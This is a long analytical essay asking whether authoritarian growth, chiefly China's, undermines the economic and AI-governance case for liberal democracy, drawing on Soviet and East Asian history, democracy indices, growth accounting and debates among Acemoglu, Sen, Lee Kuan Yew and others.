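# Does authoritarian economic success weaken the case for liberal democracy in the age of AI?

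## The claim, the challenge and what would count against either

A liberal democracy has competitive elections, civil liberties, independent courts and limits on the executive. For decades many economists and political scientists held that a country needs such institutions to stay prosperous and to lead in technology. The main reason to doubt this view is the rise of China, an autocracy where people cannot remove their rulers in fair elections and the state restricts political liberty. Critics also cite Singapore and the Gulf monarchies, though these are less persuasive examples. The argument now extends to artificial intelligence because some liberals conclude that democracies should lead in the most advanced AI and set the rules for it.

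Chinese output grew by an average of 9.01% a year from 1980 to 2022, according to World Bank data cited by the Harvard economist David Yang (2024) in *China*. Yet China scores −7 on the Polity index, which rates regimes from −10 (most autocratic) to +10 (most democratic). An economy growing at 9% doubles about every eight years, and after 42 years it is some 37 times its original size. Yang notes that the published figures are at times distorted, but even at a steady 7% the economy would have grown seventeenfold.

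### Three claims that can come apart

The liberal narrative combines three claims. The growth claim is that a country needs liberal institutions for sustained prosperity. The frontier claim is that it needs them to lead in new technology. The governance claim is that liberal democracies are the right powers, or at least the safer ones, to lead in advanced AI and govern it.

Growth does not by itself support a conclusion about governance, and even growth and technological power have not always gone together. In *Unpacking the Rise of 'Smart Authoritarianism' in China*, an interview with Justin Hendrix (2026), Dartmouth College political scientist Jennifer Lind pointed out that the Soviet Union was at best a middle-income economy and still managed a dangerous military competition with the United States. That record fits the growth claim but is some evidence against the frontier claim, at least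 where weapons are concerned. Singapore became a high-income country under one dominant party, which counts against the growth claim. But it is a city-state that has never led the world across a broad range of technologies, so it is weak evidence about the frontier.

The governance claim is even further from the economic evidence. Even if autocracies can get rich and build the best AI, someone could still believe that power over such systems is safer with governments that voters, courts and newspapers can check, and might think this more urgent than before. And if the liberals are right about growth and technology, a democracy could take the lead in AI and still handle it recklessly. Testing the governance claim requires evidence about how states behave with powerful technology, and GDP figures provide very little of that.

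### Necessary, helpful or good regardless

Each claim also comes in three strengths, and much of the quarrel consists of refuting one strength and declaring victory over another.

The strongest version of the growth claim is that growth requires liberal institutions. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences came close to saying this in *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2024* (2024), when it honoured Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson for their work on institutions. It wrote that societies with a poor rule of law and exploitative institutions "do not generate growth or change for the better." One clear counterexample would refute such a general statement, and China since 1980 looks like one.

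One of two ways to resist the challenge is to ask for more time. Robinson told the Associated Press that he doubts China can sustain its prosperity while its politics stay repressive (Local 10, *Nobel economics prize goes to 3 economists*, 2024). He may be right, but a prediction without a date can't be proved wrong. Lind recalls in Chatham House's *China’s ‘smart authoritarianism’ has upended ideas about autocracies’ limitations* (2025) that many observers already doubted in the 1990s that Chinese growth could continue. The claim needs a deadline or a threshold, such as China's entry into the high-income group, to be testable.

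The other way is to credit the growth to things the Communist Party left alone, namely private firms, foreign investment, and travel and study abroad. This has some merit, since Lind herself describes a mixture of firm political control and selective openness, which she calls smart authoritarianism. But anyone who argues this is no longer defending the need for liberal democracy, only the need for markets and some openness, which is much easier to defend.

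A weaker version is that liberal institutions help on average. Acemoglu's words on the day of the prize fit this version better than the Academy's do. He said that the laureates' work broadly "favors democracy" and that democracy is "not a panacea". He and Robinson were similarly careful in their 2019 book *The Narrow Corridor*. According to the China analyst Nicholas Bequelin in *The Perfect Dictatorship?* (2026), they think innovation is much harder under a despotic state but don't call it impossible. A single country such as China cannot refute a claim about averages. The relevant evidence compares many countries, or the same country before and after its regime changed, and economists have argued over such comparisons since the 1990s.

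The challengers must meet the same standard, and China's growth under autocracy does not show that autocracy caused it. Bequelin, reviewing Lind's book, lists other possible causes: China was a cheap exporter just as world trade opened up, it had a huge home market, and it could draw on a large entrepreneurial diaspora. He also notes that Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan modernised in similar ways, whatever their politics. He does think authoritarian rule played one specific role, by supplying factories with rural workers who lacked equal status and could not form a labour movement.

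Global Voices' *The 2024 Nobel Prize in Economic Sciences triggers debates* (2024) recounts that Acemoglu and Robinson offered Taiwan as a counterexample to the argument that Confucian societies can grow without inclusive institutions. Taiwan became a democracy and kept growing, which shows that a Chinese society can prosper without an autocrat. But the necessity version of the laureates' claim requires evidence that a Chinese society must have a democracy to prosper, and Taiwan's growth does not show that.

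Finally, someone may value liberal institutions whatever they do for growth. People may want to criticise their government without going to prison, or think they have a right to a say in the laws that bind them. Bequelin ends his review near this position, placing democracy's real advantage in "a free deliberation of what the common good should look like." Growth data can't show whether that freedom is worth having. At most, they could show how much growth a country gives up for it. If autocracies did reliably grow faster, a liberal would have to admit that loss and argue that freedom is worth it.

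Claims about technology and AI come in the same three strengths. The necessity version of the frontier claim fails if a single autocracy takes and holds the lead in a major new technology, but the average version could still be true. On governance, one can hold that no autocracy could manage advanced AI safely, that democracies would tend to manage it better, or that only governments answerable to their people have the right to make such decisions for them. Chinese growth is not evidence for or against the third view.

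### How researchers score regimes

Any comparison needs a measure of democracy, and the three in common use pick out different things.

Polity, the source of the −7, has six component measures, which cover how executives come to power, what constrains them and how open political competition is. In a description reproduced by EDGE Funders, the project recommends counting −10 to −6 as autocracy, −5 to +5 as an in-between type called anocracy, and +6 upwards as democracy. According to the guide in UCF's *The Polity Project*, Polity covers only the institutions of central government and the groups acting within their reach. It is therefore a poor measure of daily liberties.

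Freedom House, an American research and advocacy group, tries to measure those. For *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026), its staff gave each country 0 to 4 points on each of 25 indicators, with a maximum of 40 points for political rights and 60 for civil liberties. China has 9 points out of 100, Russia 12 and the United States 81.

V-Dem, a project based at the University of Gothenburg, draws on more than 4,200 scholars and other country experts. Its Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and combines two parts. The electoral part covers free and fair elections and the freedoms of speech and association that make them meaningful. The liberal part covers the rule of law, civil liberties, and checks on the executive by courts and legislature. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, give these scores for 2025:

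| Country | Liberal Democracy Index | Electoral part | Liberal part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| United States | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Singapore | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| United Arab Emirates | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Saudi Arabia | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| China | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Singapore's elections score far below America's, but the two countries' scores on courts, rights and limits on the executive are too close to rank, given the margins of error. Singapore is therefore a counterexample to the claim that prosperity requires competitive elections, but not to the claim that it requires the rule of law. China, which ranks 171st of 179 countries, scores low on both measures, so the argument depends much more on China than on Singapore.

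Nord and colleagues no longer class the United States as a liberal democracy, for the first time in over 50 years. Freedom House still rates it Free, though its score is 12 points lower than in 2005. "Democracies should lead in AI" and "America should lead in AI" are therefore separate claims, and under Nord and colleagues' classification, an American lead would no longer be a lead by a liberal democracy.

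### Catching up and leading

Prosperity is usually measured by GDP per person, the value of everything a country produces in a year divided by its population. Total GDP matters more for military power. Lind writes that China's total already equals America's by some measures, but still calls China the world's second-largest economy; Bequelin calls it the largest. The disagreement comes from whether one converts currencies at market exchange rates or adjusts for China's lower prices. Even if the totals are equal, China has about four times as many people, so its output per person is roughly a quarter of the American level.

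GDP per person also doesn't show who gained. In an article that Global Voices summarises, Acemoglu and Johnson argued that China's repressive model had contributed to its growth at the expense of exploited Chinese workers and unemployed American ones. This is a serious moral complaint, but by accepting that repression helped growth, they concede a point against the growth claim.

The speed of growth depends heavily on where a country starts. Catch-up growth comes from adopting technology and methods that richer countries already use. A poor country can buy the machines, copy the factory layout and move farmers into better-paid work. A country at the frontier has nobody to copy and must find out for itself what works. Most attempts fail, so growth is slower. Because a rate of 9% is possible only for a country that is well behind, comparing it with the American rate does not show which system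 is better.

Still, catching up is not automatic. China has narrowed the gap with rich countries, which most poor countries, whatever their politics, have failed to do. The richest fifth of countries are about 30 times richer than the poorest fifth, and the poorest are growing but not closing the gap, according to the Nobel committee's summary quoted in Conversable Economist's *A Nobel for Acemoglu, Johnson, and Robinson* (2024).

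Many liberals answered that authoritarian states could be good at mobilising labour and capital in the early stages of growth but could not innovate their way past middle income. The real test is therefore whether such states can move from catching up to leading at the frontier, and the result depends on what counts as innovation. Lind includes process innovation, such as cutting a few dollars from the cost of production, and finds China excellent at it. A sceptic who counts only new inventions would find much less innovation in the same firms. Anyone defending or attacking the claim should say in advance whether leading means inventing a technology first or making it best and cheapest.

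### Why autocracies were supposed to fall behind

Behind the liberal prediction lie two mechanisms, and Yang treats both as problems that every autocracy faces.

The commitment problem is that an unchecked ruler cannot credibly promise to leave other people's property alone. Having too much power is therefore one of an autocrat's biggest constraints. Suppose an entrepreneur can build a factory that costs 100 and will bring in 130. The ruler promises not to seize it, but she knows that nothing prevents him from changing his mind once it is built. If she puts the chance of seizure above about 23%, her expected return falls below 100 and she does not build. This can happen even if the ruler is sincere, because no court or legislature can hold him to his word. Yang finds the same problem in promises to generals, rival elites and crowds in revolt.

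The information problem is that a repressive ruler has difficulty learning the truth. A government learns what is going wrong, and where, from elections, a free press and independent interest groups. An autocrat who suppresses them has to rely on his officials, who know more than he does and have little reason to report bad news. He learns less as he tightens repression. Yang's example is the Chinese famine of 1959 to 1961, when local officials exaggerated how good conditions were to show their loyalty. Bad information and misallocated food led to an estimated 30 million deaths.

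Both problems ought to be worse near the technological frontier. A government that is copying steel mills can see from other countries roughly what it should build, and can pay for much of it itself. New technology depends more on private investors taking long-term risks and on people being free to report that a favoured project is failing. These mechanisms show that autocracy has drawbacks, but not how large they are or whether a clever ruler can reduce them. Yang argues that China has eased both problems without solving either.

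### The king's dilemma

The "king's dilemma", a phrase from Samuel Huntington's *Political Order in Changing Societies* (1968), is the usual explanation for why autocrats do not relax control that does this much damage. In Lind's version, a ruler can keep tight control and accept stagnation, or loosen it to get growth and risk being toppled by the forces this releases.

Huntington's own version was about modernising monarchs in countries such as Iran, Ethiopia and Saudi Arabia. He thought centralised power helped reform, since a king needed it to override the nobles and clergy who opposed it. But reform then created new social groups that wanted a share of power, and a system that had concentrated all authority in one man could not accommodate them. Huntington called this "success vs. survival". His grimmest case was Rwanda, whose centralised kingdom adopted European schooling and economic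 reform more readily than decentralised Burundi did, and ended in revolution and massacre. (Burundi had mass killings of its own in 1972, after he wrote.) He doubted that such kings could escape the problem by handing power to a parliament, and knew of no absolute monarchy that had passed peacefully and directly to an elected government.

Lind's version predicts a stagnant economy under a ruler who keeps control, so four decades of Chinese growth count against it unless the Party loosened its control in the ways that mattered. Huntington's version allows for growth under a centralising ruler, so the test is whether the Party can stay in power in the educated, urban society that growth has produced.

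Since 1968, the monarchies Huntington wrote about in Libya, Ethiopia, Afghanistan, Iran and Nepal have fallen, while the monarchs of Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Morocco still rule. When protests spread through the Arab world in 2011, the presidents of Tunisia and Egypt fell first, and some analysts began to argue that monarchies were sturdier. Russell Lucas (2011), in *Is the King's Dilemma Only for Presidents?*, thought that having a king rather than a president explained only part of a regime's stability, which also depended on how much pluralism a society had and how the state channelled it.

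## Soviet planning and the East Asian tigers, 1950s to 1990s

Liberals worried about the Soviet Union long before they worried about China. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev repeatedly predicted that his country would produce more per person than the United States by about 1970, and the Communist Party put the goal in its official programme in 1961. Americans took this seriously. According to *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance During the Cold War* (2018), CIA director Allen Dulles warned Congress in 1959 that if Soviet industry kept growing at 8 or 9% a year, the Soviet economy would come dangerously close to America's by 1970. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the same threat in 1960.

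### The forecasts and the slowdown

Paul Samuelson, who wrote the best-known American economics textbook of the period, put Soviet output at about half of America's in his 1961 edition and forecast that it would pull ahead between 1984 and 1997. Even to draw level by 1984, the Soviet economy had to grow about three percentage points faster than America's every year for 23 years. It didn't sustain that advantage, and Samuelson kept pushing the dates back. By 1980 they were 2002 to 2012, as Marginal Revolution's *Soviet Growth & American Textbooks* (2010) recounts. In the 1989 edition, two years before the Soviet Union dissolved, Samuelson still called its economy proof that a command economy "can function and even thrive", a passage Bryan Caplan quotes in Bet On It's *Why Were American Econ Textbooks So Pro-Soviet?*.

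Samuelson was not alone. Levy and Peart (2011), in *Soviet growth and American textbooks*, found that textbooks between 1960 and 1980 reported faster growth in the Soviet Union than in the United States, yet kept the ratio between the two economies constant. Twenty years of faster Soviet growth would have changed that ratio. They partly blame the assumption that every country already gets all it can from its workers and machines, which implies that the one that invests more must grow faster. Caplan suspects left-wing sympathies instead. But as Marginal Revolution notes, Lorie Tarshis and Robert Heilbroner were further left than Samuelson and avoided his mistake, apparently because they paid more attention to how Soviet institutions worked.

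Specialists noticed the Soviet slowdown much sooner. In January 1964 the CIA reported that growth had dropped below 2.5% in the previous two years, partly because of bad harvests, and by 1966 the Harvard economist Abram Bergson was calling the slowdown a "very familiar fact". Ofer's *Soviet Economic Growth* puts growth at 5.7% a year in the 1950s and 2.0% in the early 1980s. *New Russian Economic History*, by Zhuravskaya, Guriev and Markevich, reports that output per person peaked in 1989 at $7,112, just short of the World Bank's $7,620 line for a high-income country.

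In the late 1980s, Ofer thought history had refuted two extreme claims, that Soviet planning was the economic system of the future and that no country could modernise without basic freedoms. The second claim still looks wrong, because the Soviet Union went from 18% urban at the start of its industrial drive to 78% urban and built a large manufacturing sector without political liberty.

Early Soviet growth came from moving workers out of farming. In 1928, Zhuravskaya and colleagues report, farming employed 87% of Soviet workers but produced only 48% of output, so a worker outside farming produced about seven times as much as one on a farm. Moving a tenth of the workforce off the land would raise output by about a third, if productivity in each sector stayed the same. Stalin moved people by force, and productivity in both sectors fell below its earlier trend. In the simulations that Zhuravskaya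 and colleagues review, the Soviet economy did no better than it would have if tsarist trends had continued, and substantially worse than an economy with interwar Japan's productivity and market frictions. Some 19.7 million people were also victims of executions, political imprisonment, deportations and famines under Stalin. Neither tsarist Russia nor interwar Japan was a liberal democracy, however, so the simulations are stronger evidence against Soviet planning than against autocracy.

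Economists still argue about why growth then faded. Easterly and Fischer (1995), in *The Soviet Economic Decline*, calculated that Soviet growth from 1960 to 1989 was the worst in the world, given how much the country invested and how well it educated its people. They blamed a low elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, meaning that machines could not easily replace workers, so a country that ran out of new workers would gain less and less from each new machine. Beare (2008), in *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited*, found an error in their calculations, and correcting it changed the results substantially. Easterly and Fischer (2008), in *Reply to Brendan Beare*, accepted the criticism but said that a modified model still gave a low elasticity. Other economists blame a decline in productivity growth, which Easterly and Fischer had originally found to be roughly constant.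 Zhuravskaya and colleagues review more recent work that finds both causes. The dispute matters because any economy that keeps adding machines can face diminishing returns, while falling productivity suggests that something was wrong with how the Soviet system used them.

### What a planner cannot know

Friedrich Hayek (1945) had already identified a possible problem with central planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. He argued that nobody has all the facts on which an economy depends. A shipper knows which steamers are sailing half-empty, and a manager knows which machine is standing idle. Much of this knowledge is useless a day later, and statistics can't capture it because they lump together things that differ in ways that matter. A planner who relies on statistical reports will therefore miss it even if all his officials are honest.

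Prices avoid this difficulty. If a source of tin disappears or someone finds a new use for the metal, its price rises, and people who use tin economise without needing to know why. Some switch to substitutes, whose prices then rise, and the adjustment spreads. Each person combines what he alone knows with a price that reflects conditions everywhere else. No planner in 1945 could match that, though some people now ask whether advanced AI could.

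Soviet managers also had little reason to use what they knew. Planners set targets partly from past performance, so a manager who used a better method was given a harder target, which economists call the ratchet effect. If a factory lost money, the state covered the loss. Zhuravskaya and colleagues conclude that the failure to give individuals incentives was the key reason for the Soviet slowdown and eventual collapse.

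But Hayek argued against central planning, and nothing in his argument requires elections. An autocrat who lets prices move and firms respond to them avoids most of his objection. The Soviet failure therefore discredited central planning but left open how well an autocracy with markets would do.

The press is the part of the information problem that concerns political freedom. In a 2009 paper summarised by Zhuravskaya and colleagues, Egorov, Guriev and Sonin modelled what they call Gorbachev's dilemma, in which freer media let a ruler see which officials are failing him but also help his opponents organise. Oil money makes him less dependent on this feedback. Soviet leaders kept up censorship while oil was expensive, and Mikhail Gorbachev began his reforms when the price collapsed. The timing in one country is weak evidence, but in data on many countries from 1993 to 2007, the researchers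 also found that dictators with more natural resources allowed less media freedom.

Despite these problems, the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957 and the first human into space in 1961. Part of the explanation is a point Hayek conceded, that well-chosen experts might be in the best position to command scientific knowledge, as opposed to knowledge of time and place. A rocket programme also has one customer and a goal that everyone can check, and the state can give it priority for money and talent. Zhuravskaya and colleagues report the historian Loren Graham's view that space and nuclear technology were lavishly funded exceptions in a country that was good at producing new ideas but bad at putting them to wide use.

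American observers saw the limits of this strength at the time. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Soviet Challenge* attributed the danger to a Soviet lead in missiles, a "relatively narrow area", rather than to military spending, which was roughly equal in the two countries. Even that lead proved exaggerated. By late 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had very few intercontinental missiles. The Soviet record suggests that an autocracy can lead in a technology that the state can build as a single project, but it gives much less reason to expect a lead where the gains come from millions of people finding uses for an invention.

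### The famine of 1959 to 1961

China copied much of the Soviet system, and its famine shows how much harm the information problem can do. Yang stresses that frightened officials exaggerated local conditions. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) puts the deaths at between 16.5 and 45 million and points to a failure that did not depend on anyone lying. It finds that the countryside kept enough food on average to avoid a severe famine. Yet death rates were higher where people produced more food per head, a pattern that appears only in the famine years.

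They argue that the state took a larger share of the expected harvest from productive areas and could not adjust when the actual harvest fell short. Suppose planners expect one village to grow 200 units of grain per head and another 120, and set quotas of 100 and 20 so that each keeps 100. If both harvests come in a fifth below expectations, the more productive village has less to eat, because it keeps 60 of its 160 units while the other keeps 76 of its 96.

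The Indian economist Amartya Sen observed in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that no substantial famine had ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. Newspapers report the hunger, and a government that ignores it can expect to lose the next election. China's leaders faced neither pressure and continued disastrous policies for three years.

This is probably the best evidence that political freedom, and not just a market, protects people from economic disaster. But in *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), Sen and Jean Drèze calculated that because India's ordinary death rate was higher than China's, it lost more additional lives every eight years or so than China had lost in the famine. Indian democracy was good at preventing famines but bad at getting the government to act on chronic malnutrition and disease.

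### Autocrats with markets

South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore were a harder case for liberals because their rulers combined political control with private firms and trade. From the mid-1960s to 1990 their economies grew roughly 8 to 10% a year.

Park Chung-hee, who took power in South Korea in a coup in 1961, brought the banks under state control and directed cheap loans to firms that met export targets. In the 1970s he pushed the chaebol, South Korea's family conglomerates, into steel, shipbuilding and chemicals. Taiwan's government redistributed farmland, left most exporting to smaller firms, and funded a research institute whose work led to the founding of the chipmaker TSMC in 1987. Singapore's government sought investment from foreign multinationals, made workers save a large part of their wages, and built most of the country's housing.

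Exports eased the information problem because a manager who might fool a ministry about the quality of his factory could not fool foreign buyers for long. Economists disagree about how much state direction added. Alice Amsden, in *Asia's Next Giant* (1989), credited the Korean government with demanding results in return for its subsidies, whereas the World Bank, in *The East Asian Miracle* (1993), gave more weight to schooling, high savings and stable prices. Autocracy alone was not enough to produce such growth. The Philippines fell behind under Ferdinand Marcos, who ruled for two decades of the same period, much of the time under martial law.

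In 1987 mass protests forced South Korea's generals to accept a direct presidential election. Taiwan ended martial law the same year and held its first direct presidential election in 1996. Both economies kept growing. Aghion, Guriev and Jo, cited by Zhuravskaya and colleagues, found that South Korea moved from investment-led to innovation-led growth after the reforms that followed the late-1990s financial crisis. The reforms increased competition, and productivity rose faster, especially in industries the chaebol had dominated. South Korea was a democracy by then, which fits the liberal account, although the reforms opened markets and did not change the political system. In Singapore, by contrast, the People's Action Party has governed without interruption since 1959.

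### Does wealth bring democracy?

South Korea and Taiwan seemed to confirm modernisation theory. Seymour Martin Lipset argued in *Some Social Requisites of Democracy* (1959) that richer countries are more likely to sustain democracy. He thought that wealth brings education and a large middle class, and makes the poor less likely to support extremists. This gave liberals another response to authoritarian economic success, which was that an autocracy would not stay autocratic once it grew rich.

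In *Modernization: Theories and Facts* (1997), Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi tested two explanations for why rich countries are mostly democratic. Dictatorships might become democracies as they get richer, or countries might become democracies for many different reasons, with the rich ones more likely to stay that way. Looking at 135 countries between 1950 and 1990, they found strong support for the second explanation and little for the first. A democracy with an income below $1,000 per person, in 1985 prices, could expect to last about eight years. No democracy had fallen in a country with a higher income per person than Argentina had in 1975, which was $6,055.

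Carles Boix and Susan Stokes objected in *Endogenous Democratization* (2003) that the period was too short. They extended the data back to the nineteenth century and found that income also made democratisation more likely. When Acemoglu, Johnson, Robinson and Yared compared countries with their own past in *Income and Democracy* (2008), the link between income and democracy disappeared. So Lipset's correlation is real, but it is a weak basis for predicting that a particular rich autocracy will democratise. If Przeworski and Limongi are right, democracy in South Korea and Taiwan is likely to last, and Singapore's history is not very surprising.

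### Was there a miracle?

A different reply to the Asian success was that there was less to explain than people thought. It relies on growth accounting, which splits growth into parts:

output growth = (capital share × capital growth) + (labour share × labour growth) + growth in total factor productivity

The capital share is the part of national income that goes to the owners of machines and buildings, and labour gets the rest. Total factor productivity growth is the output growth that extra capital and labour do not explain. Suppose an economy grows at 8%, its capital at 12% and its labour at 4%, with a capital share of 0.4. Capital contributes 0.4 × 12 = 4.8 points of growth and labour contributes 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 points. Together they explain 7.2 of the 8 points, which leaves 0.8 for productivity.

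Alwyn Young did this with careful data in *The Tyranny of Numbers* (1995). He found that from 1966 to 1990 productivity grew 0.2% a year in Singapore, 1.7% in South Korea, and a little over 2% in Taiwan and Hong Kong. These rates were ordinary, even though the economies were growing very fast. Paul Krugman had used Young's earlier results in *The Myth of Asia's Miracle* (1994) to compare Singapore with Stalin's Soviet Union. Singapore had raised investment from 11% of output to more than 40%, and the employed share of its population from 27% to 51%, increases it could not repeat. If capital growth in the example above drops to 5% and labour growth to 1%, output growth falls to 3.4%.

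This reading supports the liberal view that autocrats are better at mobilising capital than at innovating. A government that doesn't fear voters can force them to save, but that doesn't help it use the savings well.

The sceptics' numbers are less certain than they appear, because they depend on the method and the assumed capital share. Chang-Tai Hsieh argued in *What Explains the Industrial Revolution in East Asia?* (2002) that if Singapore had accumulated capital without becoming more productive, the return on capital should have fallen, but it stayed constant. His method raised the estimate of Singapore's productivity growth by more than two percentage points a year, though it changed little for South Korea. Lowering the capital share from 0.4 to 0.3 in the example reduces the growth explained by inputs to 6.4 points and doubles the productivity term to 1.6.

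Growth accounting also understates what productivity contributes over time. A more productive economy has more income to invest, and the growth from that investment is counted as capital's contribution. With a capital share of 0.4, a 1% gain in productivity eventually raises output by about 1.7%, but growth accounting attributes only 1 percentage point of that to productivity. New technology is also often built into new machines, so some of its contribution may be counted as capital's too.

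The comparison with the Soviet Union is also misleading, because South Korea became rich through growth that came mostly from inputs. Inputs explain 76% of Soviet growth from 1928 to 1985 in Ofer's figures, and over 80% of South Korea's growth in Young's. Easterly and Fischer noted that Japan and South Korea had both relied on rapid capital accumulation. Soviet productivity, unlike theirs, stopped growing after 1970. Krugman was right that growth of 8% could not last, but the Asian economies slowed as they became rich, and Singapore's output per person has since passed America's.

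### Order before liberty

Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's prime minister from 1959 to 1990, based a political argument on this success. He told an audience in Manila in 1992 that a country needs discipline more than democracy to develop. In *Culture Is Destiny*, a 1994 interview with Fareed Zakaria in *Foreign Affairs*, he said that people can enjoy freedom only in an ordered state, and that Americans had let individual rights grow at the expense of public order, citing their guns, drugs and violent crime. He argued that East Asians put the family and society ahead of the individual, and that the West should not press its system on them.

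Kim Dae-jung answered him in the same magazine later that year in *Is Culture Destiny?* Kim was a South Korean dissident whom a military court had sentenced to death in 1980. He denied that democracy was foreign to Asia, noting that some two thousand years before John Locke, the Chinese philosopher Mencius taught that the people come before the king and may overthrow one who governs badly. South Koreans elected Kim president in 1997, and he oversaw many of the reforms that followed the financial crisis.

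Kim's reply works well against the claim about culture, and Taiwan's democracy supports it. But Lee also argued that a poor country should first establish order and grow, and can think about liberty later. That argument does not depend on culture, and South Korea and Taiwan did grow before they democratized.

Sen argued in *Development as Freedom* that Lee's evidence was selective, since Botswana had been both a democracy and one of the fastest-growing economies in the world, and cross-country statistics did not clearly support either side. The policies that had helped East Asia, such as land reform, mass schooling and openness to trade, did not require an authoritarian government.

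Sen also argued that liberty is valuable whether or not it brings economic gains. He defined development as expanding what people are free to do and be, which makes political freedom part of development as well as a means to it. A rich person still lacks something worth having if the state forbids her to speak or take part in public debate. By that standard, Singapore in 1990 was highly developed in some respects and not in others.

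Lee could have accepted this and still asked the poor to wait, arguing that they care more about food than about voting. Sen replied that only free elections can show whether they do. India's 1977 election came close to being such a test. Indira Gandhi had suspended civil liberties for almost two years, and one of the world's poorest electorates voted her out.

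## China's growth and innovation without liberalisation, 1978 to now

In December 1978, as Deng Xiaoping was taking charge of China, an electrician named Wei Jingsheng put up a poster in Beijing demanding democracy. He called it a fifth modernisation, to add to the four in the government's programme, which were farming, industry, defence and science. A court sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

Deng went ahead with the economic reforms. Farmers could sell whatever they grew above a quota, foreign firms could invest in special zones on the coast from 1980, and private business gradually became legal. In the late 1990s the state closed or sold tens of thousands of its own firms, and in 2001 China joined the World Trade Organization. By the World Bank's count, nearly 800 million Chinese people left extreme poverty in four decades. South Korea and Taiwan had grown first and democratised later,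 and many Western observers expected China to do the same. Others thought growth would stop if China didn't democratise.

### What the forecasters expected

Francis Fukuyama argued in *The End of History?* (1989) that liberal democracy had no serious rival as an ideal, though it might take a long time to win in practice. He noted that over 20,000 Chinese students, most of them children of the elite, were studying in the West. He found it hard to believe that, once they came home to run the country, they would accept China being the only country in Asia untouched by democratisation. In June 1989, about when the essay appeared, the army killed hundreds of protesters in Beijing, and perhaps many more. Many later students did come home to run companies, laboratories and ministries, but the Party kept its monopoly on power. Fukuyama's claim about ideals has held up better, since even the Party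 calls its system a "whole-process people's democracy".

In a speech in March 2000, Bill Clinton urged Congress to open trade with China permanently. He predicted that joining the World Trade Organization would loosen the state's hold on people's working lives, and that people with more economic freedom would demand a greater say. He joked that controlling the internet would be like trying to nail Jell-O to the wall. He was right that private employers would replace the state in most people's working lives. He also said that trade wouldn't create a free society overnight, but a quarter of a century later, China has over a billion internet users and one of the most effective systems of censorship in the world.

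In *The Coming Collapse of China* (2001), Gordon Chang predicted that the Chinese state would fall within five years, perhaps ten. Because he set a date, we can say that he was wrong. Some optimists were wrong too. In 2020 the Centre for Economics and Business Research, a British consultancy, forecast that China's economy would overtake America's by 2028, but at market exchange rates China's output fell from about 76% of America's in 2021 to about 64% in 2024.

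In *Why Nations Fail* (2012), Acemoglu and Robinson made the most careful forecast that China's growth would stall. They call institutions extractive if a narrow elite can use them to take wealth from everyone else. They argued that a country with such institutions can grow for a while by copying foreign technology, but that the elite will eventually block innovation because it threatens established interests. Their example was Dai Guofang, who began building a large private steel plant in competition with state firms. In 2004 the authorities halted the project and arrested him. Acemoglu and Robinson expected China's growth to continue for some time and then end, particularly once the country reached middle-income living standards.

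By official figures, the Chinese economy has more than doubled since that book came out. But growth has fallen by almost half, and income per person is still slightly below the World Bank's line for a high-income country. The forecast therefore hasn't failed yet, but its real test will come soon. If China crosses the line and keeps closing the gap with America under the same political system, Acemoglu and Robinson will have been wrong about the most important case.

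In *Why China Can't Innovate* (*Harvard Business Review*, 2014), Regina Abrami, William Kirby and Warren McFarlan argued that Chinese people were creative but that the Party's control over universities and companies would limit what they could do. That prediction is hard to refute. The claim in the title is easier to refute, because Chinese firms have since become world leaders in electric cars, batteries and drones.

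### Promises people could partly believe

Most of these forecasts assumed that the Party could not get people to invest and innovate without giving up power. Yang's explanation of how the Party managed this starts with the commitment problem. In this account, the Party gave citizens, firms and officials a reason to want the system to last, and kept the rewards scarce enough that people competed for them.

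These promises only had to make investment worth the risk. In the factory example, an entrepreneur refuses to build if she thinks the chance of seizure is above about 23%. If the Party lowers that chance to 15%, her expected return is 0.85 × 130 = 110.5, which is more than the 100 she spends, so she builds even though no court protects her.

For ordinary citizens the main reward was the prospect of rising in society. The national college entrance exam is a reliable route to better work, though an unfair one because richer families can spend more on preparation. A student who scores just above the cutoff for an elite college later earns significantly more than one who scores just below. Rural people could hope to move to a city and perhaps eventually gain urban legal status, which gives access to better schools and welfare. As long as people expected to benefit from growth, they had less reason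 to demand redistribution, which an autocrat can't credibly promise anyway.

From the late 1990s the state let households buy and trade long leases on their homes. By 2015 nearly 90% of city dwellers owned property, and housing made up about two-thirds of owners' assets. People with that much of their wealth in a home have a lot to lose from instability. Yang admits that nobody has shown directly that home ownership increases support for the Party, and he relies partly on studies of American homeowners and of Israelis who owned shares.

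In 2002 the Communist Party, officially the party of the working class, changed its doctrine to admit business owners, and many later took seats in the national legislature. A seat brings little power over policy, but it gives them contacts and some sign that the Party wants them to succeed. Firms are safer still if the regime needs their products. Companies that sell facial recognition to the police can expect the state to leave them alone, but tutoring companies have no such protection.

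Local officials mattered most to ordinary firms. The Party promoted officials whose areas grew faster than their neighbours'. Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou found this pattern among provincial leaders between 1979 and 1995. An official who wants promotion needs local firms to expand, so he has a reason not to rob them. He will also find them land, speed up their permits and protect them from rivals in the next province. That protection improves his area's growth figures but harms the country as a whole.

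This part of the theory is disputed. Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu studied the Party's Central Committee in *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party* (2012) and found no evidence that members gained higher rank by delivering economic growth. Education and ties to powerful leaders mattered instead. Both findings could be right if promotions depend on performance in the provinces and on connections at the top, but growth would still play a smaller role than in the simple version of the theory.

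### Learning more without giving up control

To ease the information problem, the Party began to tolerate some activity it could have suppressed. Millions of social media posts on sensitive subjects stay online, thousands of street protests take place each year, and villages have held competitive elections. The leadership learns from angry posts and small protests which local officials are corrupt and where unrest may break out. But censors act quickly when people try to organise large protests or expose scandals at the top, and the Party has never allowed open elections at county level or above.

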